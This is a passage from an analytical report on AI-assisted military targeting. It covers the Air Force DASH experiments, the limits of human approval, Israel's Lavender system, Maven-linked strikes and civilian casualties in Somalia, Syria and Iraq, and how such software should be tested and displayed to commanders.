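The threshold compares firing with holding back for good, but commanders can often wait. Suppose a second drone can arrive in ten minutes and its view will settle the question. A real launcher has a 30 percent chance of getting away before then. If letting one launcher go costs 1 and killing the farmer costs 19, the expected costs are:

| Chance that it is a launcher | Fire now | Hold back | Wait for the second drone |
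|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 9.88 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 96% | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

At 96 percent, the finding is above the threshold, but waiting is still better than firing unless the launcher's chance of getting away exceeds 79 percent. At 99 percent, the commander should fire at once, because the risk of losing the launcher outweighs the small remaining chance of a mistake.

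A second look is useful only if it could change the decision. Another forty seconds of video from the same side would show the same tubes in the same low sun. An independent report that is 20 times as likely for a launcher would raise the probability from 48 percent to just under 95 percent, which would still leave the commander slightly short of the threshold for firing. A view of somebody unloading pipes would settle the decision against firing.

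A building has almost no chance of escaping, so there is usually little disadvantage in waiting unless the people or weapons inside can leave. The school in Minab is the clearest example. Software that ranks targets by time to strike does not account for a truck being more likely to escape than a barn.

### The case for speed

A launcher's crew can fire and drive off within minutes. Every minute that staff spend copying coordinates between programs raises the chance that the launcher will get away and fire again, perhaps at a town, so delay can kill people even when nobody has made a visible mistake. Defenders may have only seconds to respond to incoming missiles. In May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the Iran campaign (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic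 Fury*).

Faster planning can also leave time to check the target. Suppose the truck will leave in ten minutes. Staff who need 19 minutes to plan a strike will be too late, however sure they are of the target. If software drafts the plan in one minute, they have nine minutes left to find out whether the truck is a launcher.

People can also absorb only so much information. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that develops battle-management software, worries that sending decision-makers ever more data will overload them, and that machines will have to take over some of it.

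Supporters of Israel's systems make a broader version of the argument. Neustein's op-ed *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026) defends the use of Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. According to the summary in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, she argues that the United States had almost two decades in Afghanistan to study its targets, while Israel faced more than 240 hostages held in Gaza, threats on several other fronts and allies who wanted a short war. Analysts working by hand could not have kept up, she argues, and the army might have fallen back on less precise methods.

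This explains why the army wanted to process intelligence quickly, but it is a weaker reason to decide quickly about each person. A hostage crisis that lasts for months puts pressure on the whole campaign, while a suspect who sleeps at home every night will usually still be there after another hour of checking.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run a series of public two-week experiments in Las Vegas to test how much time software can save. In the series, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams from industry and the Air Force work beside battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces in combat, and build tools for one part of their job. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which battle managers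 worked through a simulated combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software.

| Experiment | Task | People without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, similar error rate |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for an identified target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
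| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a complete plan of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 1 assignment in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 in the same time, by one captain's account |

In DASH 1, the software always came second, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

Accounts of DASH 2 differ on how well the software performed. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software was about as accurate as people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude was more cautious. He said some of the plans would not have worked and the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He attributed this partly to the developers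 having had only two weeks.

Automated tools can produce more solutions than people have time to review. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, though its developers could have raised that to more than 90 percent with one adjustment. At 70 percent, 90 of 300 solutions would not work. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes for one problem. Nobody would read them all, so which ones people consider depends largely on the order in which the software lists them.

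DASH 3 produced the best evidence for the software. The people's plans were valid less than half the time, so a slow human process didn't guarantee good plans. However, the 97 percent figure is for the best tool, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives no average for the seven teams. The simulation also didn't fully include weather. Staff added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield, so the test may have largely left out the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH 2.

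In MASH, the "Multi" version of DASH, the Air Force chained together tools from different companies. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends again showed much faster decisions, though the data analysis was not finished (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Another DASH followed in July 2026, with rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the tools freed up operators' attention, but gives no performance figures.

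These numbers all come from Air Force officials and press releases, and none has a margin of error. They mostly measure whether a plan suits its target, not whether the target was labelled correctly. Ohlund said the tools in MASH also identified and categorised objects, but he gave no error rate for that step.

### Does human approval make unreliable output safe?

Officials usually answer doubts about unreliable software by pointing to the person who approves its output. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the 2025 experiments, told SIGNAL Media that the final decision-maker would always be human. He added that the number of available decisions was great and that they were coming faster and faster. Spelled out, the argument from human approval runs:

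1. The person has time to examine each finding.
2. The person has evidence independent of the finding.
3. The person can recognise an error.
4. The person is free to refuse.
5. Therefore, wrong findings will not lead to wrong strikes.

The argument needs all four premises. For example, even with a whole day, an officer can't correct a red symbol if the symbol is all they can see.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and a proper review of each takes 30 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 500 person-hours, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts for one day. With only ten reviewers working the same shift, each target would get about seven minutes. These figures are illustrative, since staff review many targets well in advance, especially fixed ones. Early reviews save time on the day, but they have to be recent enough to rely on. Lack of time is also partly a staffing decision, because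 a headquarters that would struggle to find 42 trained reviewers overnight could find them if it had months to prepare an air campaign.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) require an analyst to independently examine each suggestion from Gospel (Habsora). According to *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), the analyst considers the sources behind the suggestion and, where relevant, additional sources. An analyst could therefore follow the rule without independent evidence, by rereading the same intercepts the software used. That might reveal a misreading, but not a fault in the intercepts themselves.

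Additional signatures provide less protection when the reviewers rely on the same information and miss the same errors. An analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander all take part in the Israeli process, and RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* says that a military lawyer must also sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. If each of the four independently caught half the errors, one error in 16 would get through, compared with half if they all read the same summary and missed the same errors.

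People can correct a machine when they can see its mistake, as the West Point cadets often did with aircraft. The DASH 2 errors were harder to spot, because noticing an unsuitable sensor requires knowing both the sensor and the weather. As software improves, obvious mistakes will probably become rarer, and reviewers will need more expertise to spot the rest.

The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* defends Israeli commanders by pointing out that they cancelled or suspended many proposed attacks. This is evidence that they could refuse proposals, but it doesn't show that they refused the right ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and a commander rejects 30 percent at random, about 70 of the remaining 700 will be wrong, which is the same 10 percent error rate as before.

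Refusing a strike can also be harder than approving one. An officer who rejects a real launcher as a target may learn of the mistake that evening, when the launcher kills someone they know, but may never find out that a strike they approved hit a farm truck. Even without orders or quotas, this makes wrongly holding back feel worse than wrongly striking.

Lauren Kahn, a co-author of the West Point study, thinks that a person in the loop gives a false sense of security. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The computer sets the angle better than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch and remain responsible. Kahn concludes that armed forces should rely on testing, training and good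 design, and not assume that human control is always safer.

The example works because the Navy can observe the result of every launch within seconds. An army often never learns whether the truck it destroyed was a launcher, so it has much less evidence that its software can be trusted as much. Kahn is still right that human approval can reduce wrong strikes if the reviewer has the time, evidence, skill and freedom to prevent them, but requiring human approval doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

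### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known test of this argument in war is the Israeli army's Lavender system. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers to report that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. The officers put the number as high as 37,000 in the first weeks of the war, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), and described an internal assessment that found about one identification in ten was wrong. Nobody outside the army has audited that figure.

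One of the officers described spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", according to a Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) adds that the check was normally just to make sure the target was male.

Such a check can catch only one kind of mistake. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of whom are not militants, and ten of those 100 are women. The check removes the ten women and leaves the 90 men, so the error rate falls from 10 to 9.1 percent.

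Israel denies almost all of this. The IDF says Lavender is a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It says an entry cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst must assess the intelligence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of the likely civilian harm. The army repeated this position in an update to its account in October 2026.

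Part of the disagreement arises because the IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the early weeks of the war. The rules require an analyst to examine each target, but the public account of them gives no minimum time or standard, so a 20-second examination could comply. The officers may also have seen only one stage of the process that the IDF describes. Testimony from six anonymous officers can't establish how the whole army worked, but the army has not published records of review times or rejections that would disprove it.

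Lack of time does not fully explain such short checks. An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Reviewing 37,000 names for 30 minutes each would take 18,500 hours, which a hundred people on 12-hour shifts could complete in just over two weeks. At 20 seconds each, the list would take about 206 hours, or two hours per person. Israel called up about 300,000 reservists, though few were trained analysts, and half an hour may be far too short to establish whether somebody belongs to an armed group.

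How certain commanders required a finding to be may have mattered more than how long the check took. Israeli systems rank people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, so someone has to set a cut-off. In the invented set of 200 detections, lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.50 raised wrong symbols from 12 to 75. A hurried reviewer who caught one error in ten would reduce the 75 only to about 67.

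Little public evidence shows where Israel set this level. In a Washington Post report reprinted in the NZ Herald, an expert said the army appeared to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties, which is a separate threshold. Two of Abraham's sources said early rules allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the human-led process more accurate.

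Under the formula, if one identification in ten is wrong, p is 90 percent, and striking is justified only if killing an innocent man is less than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alone for now. Many commanders would accept that for somebody about to fire a rocket. If the target is a junior member asleep at home, waiting another day would do much less harm, so the threshold should be higher.

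Even the 90 percent could have fallen during the war. Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications and found methods that treated frequent changes of phone or address as signs of membership, though it couldn't confirm exactly what Lavender used. Such changes may have been informative in peacetime, but once most people in Gaza had fled their homes, ordinary families changed addresses and shared phones too.

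### Whether the saved time goes into checking or into more targets

Software that saves time leaves an army with a choice. Suppose staff spend 25 minutes gathering information on each target and five minutes checking it, so that 50 hours of work cover 100 targets. One proposal in ten is wrong, and the five-minute check catches half the errors. Software then cuts the gathering to one minute. If a 29-minute check would catch 90 percent of errors, the same 50 hours can produce very different results:

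| Use of the 50 hours | Targets reviewed | Minutes of checking each | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Saved time goes into checking | 100 | 29 | 1 |
| Saved time goes into more targets | 500 | 5 | 25 |

Most of the public evidence resembles the bottom row. After DASH 2, Ohlund said that the output would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that in MASH, Captain Adam Sochia's team had needed almost an hour for one assignment, then completed five or six in about the same time with the tool, or about ten minutes each. The software did much of the drafting, so the team may have checked each plan as carefully as before, but Henley doesn't report how long checking took.

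In Gaza, the officer who described 20-second checks added that the system "saved a lot of time". The most quoted Israeli figure is also about output. Gospel could generate up to 100 targets a day, while analysts had found about 50 a year, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute. The comparison goes back to Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, who was talking about a short operation in May 2021. It compares one busy day with a yearly average and counts proposed targets, not strikes. Four people on 12-hour shifts could review about 100 targets a day at half an hour each, so this rate alone would not have forced anyone to rush.

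Finding more targets can lead to more destruction even if every target is lawful. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany call this an erosion of restraint. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. Shereshevsky stresses that the argument is theoretical and that nobody knows whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such systems.

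Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before, by producing targets at unprecedented speed and making mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. GRIP thinks that the destruction might have been the same without AI, given the scale of Israel's retaliation, but that there is no way to tell. The speed of the targeting is much better documented than its effect on the death toll. An army determined to bomb can do so by area and from old lists, as air forces did long before computers. If it wants to justify each strike individually, though, it needs a supply of individual targets, and software removes the limit on that supply.

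## Civilian harm in the field: what the record shows

Determining whether AI-assisted intelligence makes strikes more or less harmful to civilians would require comparing the harm a strike did with the harm the same strike would have done without the software, which nobody can do directly. The closest substitute is to compare two groups of strikes that differ only in whether staff used AI, but public records hardly ever provide such groups.

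### Why outsiders can't tell which strikes used AI

The US military classifies how many of its strikes Maven's algorithms have aided since late 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. Congress may not know much more. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March 2026 whether AI had helped pick the school in Minab as a target, and that they were still waiting for an official explanation later that month.

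Airwars has read hundreds of the military's reviews of civilian deaths and found that they cover whether a strike harmed civilians, but not which technology helped choose the target.

Information about the harm itself is also becoming scarcer. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty assessments in spring 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) reports that some of the command's announcements no longer give the specific area of a strike. Monitors will struggle to match those strikes to local reports of deaths.

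### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt at a comparison concerns Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007. Maven's AI reached US special forces at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article, gives Airwars' figures for the two years on either side:

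| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore come from the increase in strikes, and 19 from the higher number of deaths per strike.

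The rise in the rate is weak evidence. A strike on a crowded place can kill 19 people, so one or two such strikes could account for the whole rise. The share of strikes that harmed anyone is less sensitive to any one strike, but it rests on about nine strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. The gap between the two periods is six percentage points or slightly more, with a margin of error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance.

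The death counts are uncertain too. For the whole campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths that Airwars considers fairly reported or that the United States has confirmed, and 244 to 407 that local sources have alleged. The US military has confirmed only five. The 25 and 79 deaths in the comparison total 104, which is more than the lower, better-supported estimate of 91 for the whole campaign, so the comparison probably includes some weaker allegations. This matters little if local reporting was equally good in both periods, but nobody has shown that it was.

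American policy changed at about the same time as the software. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2020). This removed an Obama-era rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm per strike or both. The looser rules applied for about nine of the 24 months before Maven, so the first column covers periods under both policies.

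Maven may have had little influence at first. The special operators initially disconnected it, so some strikes in the second column probably involved no AI. Bot Mutiny cites Manson's finding that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. Somalia should have been easier, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

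Later years suggest that presidents affect the number of strikes much more than software does. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by about three quarters under Biden, while Maven spread through the US military.

Shabibi finds no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, and the figures support that, but they don't show that it increased harm either. Deaths per strike could have risen from 0.39 to 0.52 because Maven made strikes deadlier, with the looser rules making no difference. The same rise could have occurred if the looser rules alone would have raised the rate to, say, 0.60 and Maven prevented some of those deaths.

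### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat, who lost his right hand and later part of the arm, says the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

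The detection of a vehicle was correct, but if Barakat is right, it was a mistake to treat the vehicle as a threat. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the military's confidential report on the attack. Troops watched the van drive 165 metres towards them before an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. At 15 miles an hour, that gave the driver two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The van would have needed about 25 seconds to drive the 165 metres at that speed, so warning shots at the start of that stretch would have given him roughly ten times as long to react.

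A pilot thought that secondary explosions showed there were weapons on board, but the report could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex to set out the evidence that the men were enemy fighters, but Central Command later found no record of one. The command initially rejected the claims of civilian deaths as not credible. NPR (2024) reported that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation by August 2024 but never released the results.

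Without Maven, the van might have driven past unharmed, or it might have surprised the soldiers at close range and they might have killed all three men. If Maven did bring the van to the commander's attention, it contributed to the deaths by correctly detecting a vehicle, which a more precise detector would also have reported.

### The student at al-Qaim

The US military has not established whether AI played any part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim on the night of 2 February 2024. He was standing next to a parked car when the strike hit it. The United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, after a drone attack killed three American troops in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the night's targets.

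The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. When reporters asked whether AI was to blame, Central Command gave two answers, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). A spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that staff had used AI at any point in the targeting. The command then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. The second answer suggests that the military doesn't keep records that would reveal the use of AI, and without such records the first answer isn't reassuring.

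Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, concluded in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the military could not trace the intelligence that led it to select the target. It is also possible that the records exist but nobody has connected them to the file on al-Rawi's death.

Even proof that Maven selected the car would not show that a software error killed al-Rawi. Central Command found no errors in its analysts' vetting or its estimate of collateral damage. If the car was a lawful target, the software may have identified it correctly. The Independent reports that al-Rawi stepped outside after hearing noise overhead and died within seconds, so an image taken a minute earlier might have shown an empty street. Even without a software error, AI could have contributed to his death by finding a car that the military would not otherwise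 have struck.

### Kunduz and Kabul

People have made comparable errors with little or no AI. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building the Taliban had seized. The US military's investigation found that the crew's equipment directed them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that roughly matched a spoken description. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. An automatic check, which wouldn't require AI, could have found it almost instantly.

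A 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family. Maven played no part in it, according to Kraus, but one member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video.

That claim is only partly convincing. The analysts misinterpreted what they saw, so a detector that correctly labelled the car, the bag and the water containers would not have removed their suspicion. But the military's investigation also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss. A detector might have drawn attention to the child, as Maven once found a person in the bushes during a raid in Somalia. Somebody would then have had to notice the alert and call off the strike within two minutes.

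The strikes in Kunduz, Kabul and Minab can't establish whether people make more errors than software. They are well known because they went terribly wrong, and calculating an error rate also requires a count of the strikes that went as planned.

### What supports the claim that AI protects civilians

Palantir now makes civilian protection a focus of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. The statements that Bot Mutiny quotes include no casualty figures.

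One of Maven's developers, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have made that mistake. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said. Maven was worse than human analysts at identifying objects, according to the Pentagon's 2024 figures. Newer models may have closed that gap, but a better recognition rate would not show that fewer civilians die. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives without specifying how.

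Software could plausibly reduce civilian harm by spotting a person near a target whom analysts had missed, or by locating the target so precisely that a smaller weapon would do. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. If software is already doing this, there should be evidence, such as a list of strikes that commanders called off because the software had found civilians. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published such a list.

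### Harm per strike and total harm

A system could reduce the harm from each strike and still increase the total, because

total deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike.

With 153 strikes in Somalia instead of 64, deaths per strike would have had to fall 58 percent, from 0.39 to 0.16, to keep total deaths at 25.

A more accurate system can increase the number of strikes because it finds targets that nobody would otherwise have found. It can also change where the strikes take place. Suppose an army mostly finds enemy fighters in remote camps. It then gets software that makes each kind of strike 20 percent less deadly for civilians, but that also finds many more fighters in towns:

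| | Strikes on camps | Deaths per camp strike | Strikes in towns | Deaths per town strike | Total deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 80 | 0.10 | 20 | 1.00 | 28 | 0.28 |
| With software | 100 | 0.08 | 100 | 0.80 | 88 | 0.44 |

Both kinds of strike are now safer, but three times as many civilians die. The average number of civilian deaths per strike has also risen by more than half, because many more of the strikes hit towns. The increase in Somalia could have happened in the same way, without any particular strike being more dangerous than it would have been before.

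A higher total from air strikes is not necessarily worse for civilians overall. In 2025, American aircraft supported troops from Puntland, in northern Somalia, as they drove the Islamic State out of a mountain range, Long War Journal reports. With less air support, those troops might have used more artillery, or the militants might have stayed and killed more people. A full comparison would count everyone either side killed with the additional strikes and everyone they would have killed without them. The number without the strikes is a guess, and anyone who wants to justify a strike has a reason to guess high.

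### Records that would settle the question

The US military could answer much of this from its own files if it recorded the following for every strike:

- whether the software found the target or only displayed it, and which version of the model staff used
- what staff knew from other sources, and whether they would have attacked anyway
- who approved the strike, under which rules, at what time of day and with which weapon
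- how many civilians staff expected to kill, and how many an investigation later found, including from interviews with survivors

A study of the software's effect on civilian deaths would also need records of the strikes that commanders rejected or called off, because only those records would show any lives the software saved. Investigators should count the dead before learning whether AI was involved, so that their opinion of AI can't affect the count.

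The file on each strike should include the rules for authorising it and the time of day, because both affect civilian casualties. A review of 884 air operations in four countries linked civilian casualties to the authorisation rules, with especially heavy losses at night and in the early morning, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. If Maven led to more night strikes, an analyst who ignored the hour could blame the software's accuracy for harm that came from attacking while families were at home.

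With such records, researchers could compare sites that already had Maven with sites still waiting for it, under the same president and the same rules. That would be better than comparing two periods in one country. Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, according to Kraus, presumably not all at once. If harm per strike changed only at sites that had Maven, a change in national policy would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would still have to check whether the busiest or most dangerous sites got it first.

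A comparison would need about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 percent in the share of strikes that harm civilians. Somalia had 217 strikes in both periods together, so even with perfect records, a comparison there could miss an effect of that size.

The war with Iran had more than enough strikes for a study of AI's effect on civilian deaths, but Maven supported almost all the American strikes, according to Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). With so few American strikes made without Maven, researchers would have to compare targets that the software found with targets from older lists. Many of the software's targets would be vehicles, while most of those from older lists would be buildings, so a difference in deaths might have little to do with AI.

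## What reliable decision support would require

Better strike records would eventually show whether this software protects civilians. But armies already rely on it, and most known failures suggest fairly specific remedies. Some need few resources, while others need staff, money or time during a war.

### Testing people and software together

The simplest test gives the software labelled images and counts its mistakes. It can't show what a tired officer will do with those mistakes.

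Suppose that 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers in a quiet room, with five minutes for each recommendation, catch 40 of the errors. At wartime pace, with one minute for each, they catch only 10. The number of errors that get through rises from 10 to 40, but a test of the software alone would show 95 percent accuracy in both cases.

A better test would use the officers who will work with the system, at their normal desks, under real deadlines, and at the end of a long shift. Testers would give them cases with known answers. Some recommendations would be wrong, and some cases would include a school or clinic that the software doesn't mention, so that testers could count omissions too. A second group would work on the same cases without the software. Testers would also have to count the correct recommendations that people rejected, because otherwise a team could get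 a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Airports do something similar during real screening. Their software inserts images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of passengers' luggage and records whether the screener notices. An army could run the same kind of test during an exercise by adding a school to a target list. Doing so in a live campaign would be dangerous because the false entry might reach a missile crew.

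### What 300 trials without an error show

If a system's error rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 1 percent error rate therefore has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score on 300 trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

According to the statistical rule of three, if n trials produce no errors, the error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence.

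| Trials without an error | Error rate is probably below | Wrong entries this could mean in a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A single mistake in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The trials must also be independent and varied. Three hundred video frames of the same truck amount to little more than one trial. If 30 of the 300 trials took place in fog, a perfect score shows only that the error rate in fog is probably below 10 percent.

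At ten minutes each, 3,000 trials would take 500 hours of the reviewers' time, and a new model might require new trials. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, suggest testing every change as it is made, as software companies do. Developers could run each new version on a fixed set of difficult cases, kept out of the training data, and save the full team test for larger changes.

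### The American capacity to test in 2026

The Pentagon has a long tradition of testing. The National Academies concluded in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the Air Force would be far less capable and safe without its disciplined approach to testing.

The Pentagon has since lost much of its central testing capacity. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports independently on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that he cut its staff roughly in half, allowing seven days for the cuts, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Schmidt and Guertin, its last two directors before the cuts, put the loss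 of resources at 80 percent, perhaps because they also count contractors.

In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E says it plans to study how "recent T&E workforce reductions" have affected its expertise, which suggests the Pentagon made the cuts before it knew which skills it would lose. DOT&E lists software integration and data analytics among the skills needed to measure the risks of AI.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, another unit, the Responsible AI Office, began to develop clearer testing procedures in spring 2026 but then lost staff too. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, a team to assess AI models and a committee to oversee them. By August, the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed.

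The demand for testing has grown. Pentagon policy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of their release, and in May 2026 the number of companies authorised to supply them to the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department relies on the vendors' own benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, also finds that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

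These critics are not neutral, since Schmidt and Guertin want to rebuild an office they once ran and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. But the Pentagon could answer much of their criticism by publishing a recent test. It has done this kind of test before, when testers compared Maven with human analysts in the same Army corps for the evaluations behind the 2024 figures. Kane and Chaudhry want independent laboratories to repeat that comparison on classified data with every new version, and to measure how closely operators check the results when working at wartime speed.

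### What to show beside a finding

A red symbol hides most of what a commander needs to judge it. For the farm truck, a more useful display might look like this:

| Question | Answer on the screen |
|---|---|
| What did the detector report? | Launcher (0.87); next choice, truck (0.10) |
| When did anyone last see the vehicle? | 06:10, for forty seconds, from one side |
| How much independent support is there? | Little: the villager could have made the same mistake, and the radio could belong to a dozen vehicles or buildings |
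| How old is the depot record? | Last checked three years ago |
| Has anyone tested the detector in these conditions? | Not on farm vehicles |
| What would help to settle it? | A view of the other side, or of anyone unloading |

The third row guards against double counting, and the second and fourth against mistaking a fresh screen for fresh information.

The software can fill in the row on tested conditions by comparing the current sensor, season, weather and region with a list of the conditions in its tests. If testers never tried the detector in snow, the display can show "untested" whenever it snows. This comparison doesn't depend on tools that detect AI failures automatically or tell operators when errors are more likely, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn generally don't exist yet. The map should also show where the software abstains.

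A commander can't read six rows for each of 1,000 symbols, so the map might show only the age of the last observation, the number of independent sources and whether conditions match those in the tests. Somebody also has to enter this information, and old records may not contain it. IAPS imagines a similar display, but no published trial appears to have tested whether such a display helps officers reject the right targets.

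### Warnings that stop the process

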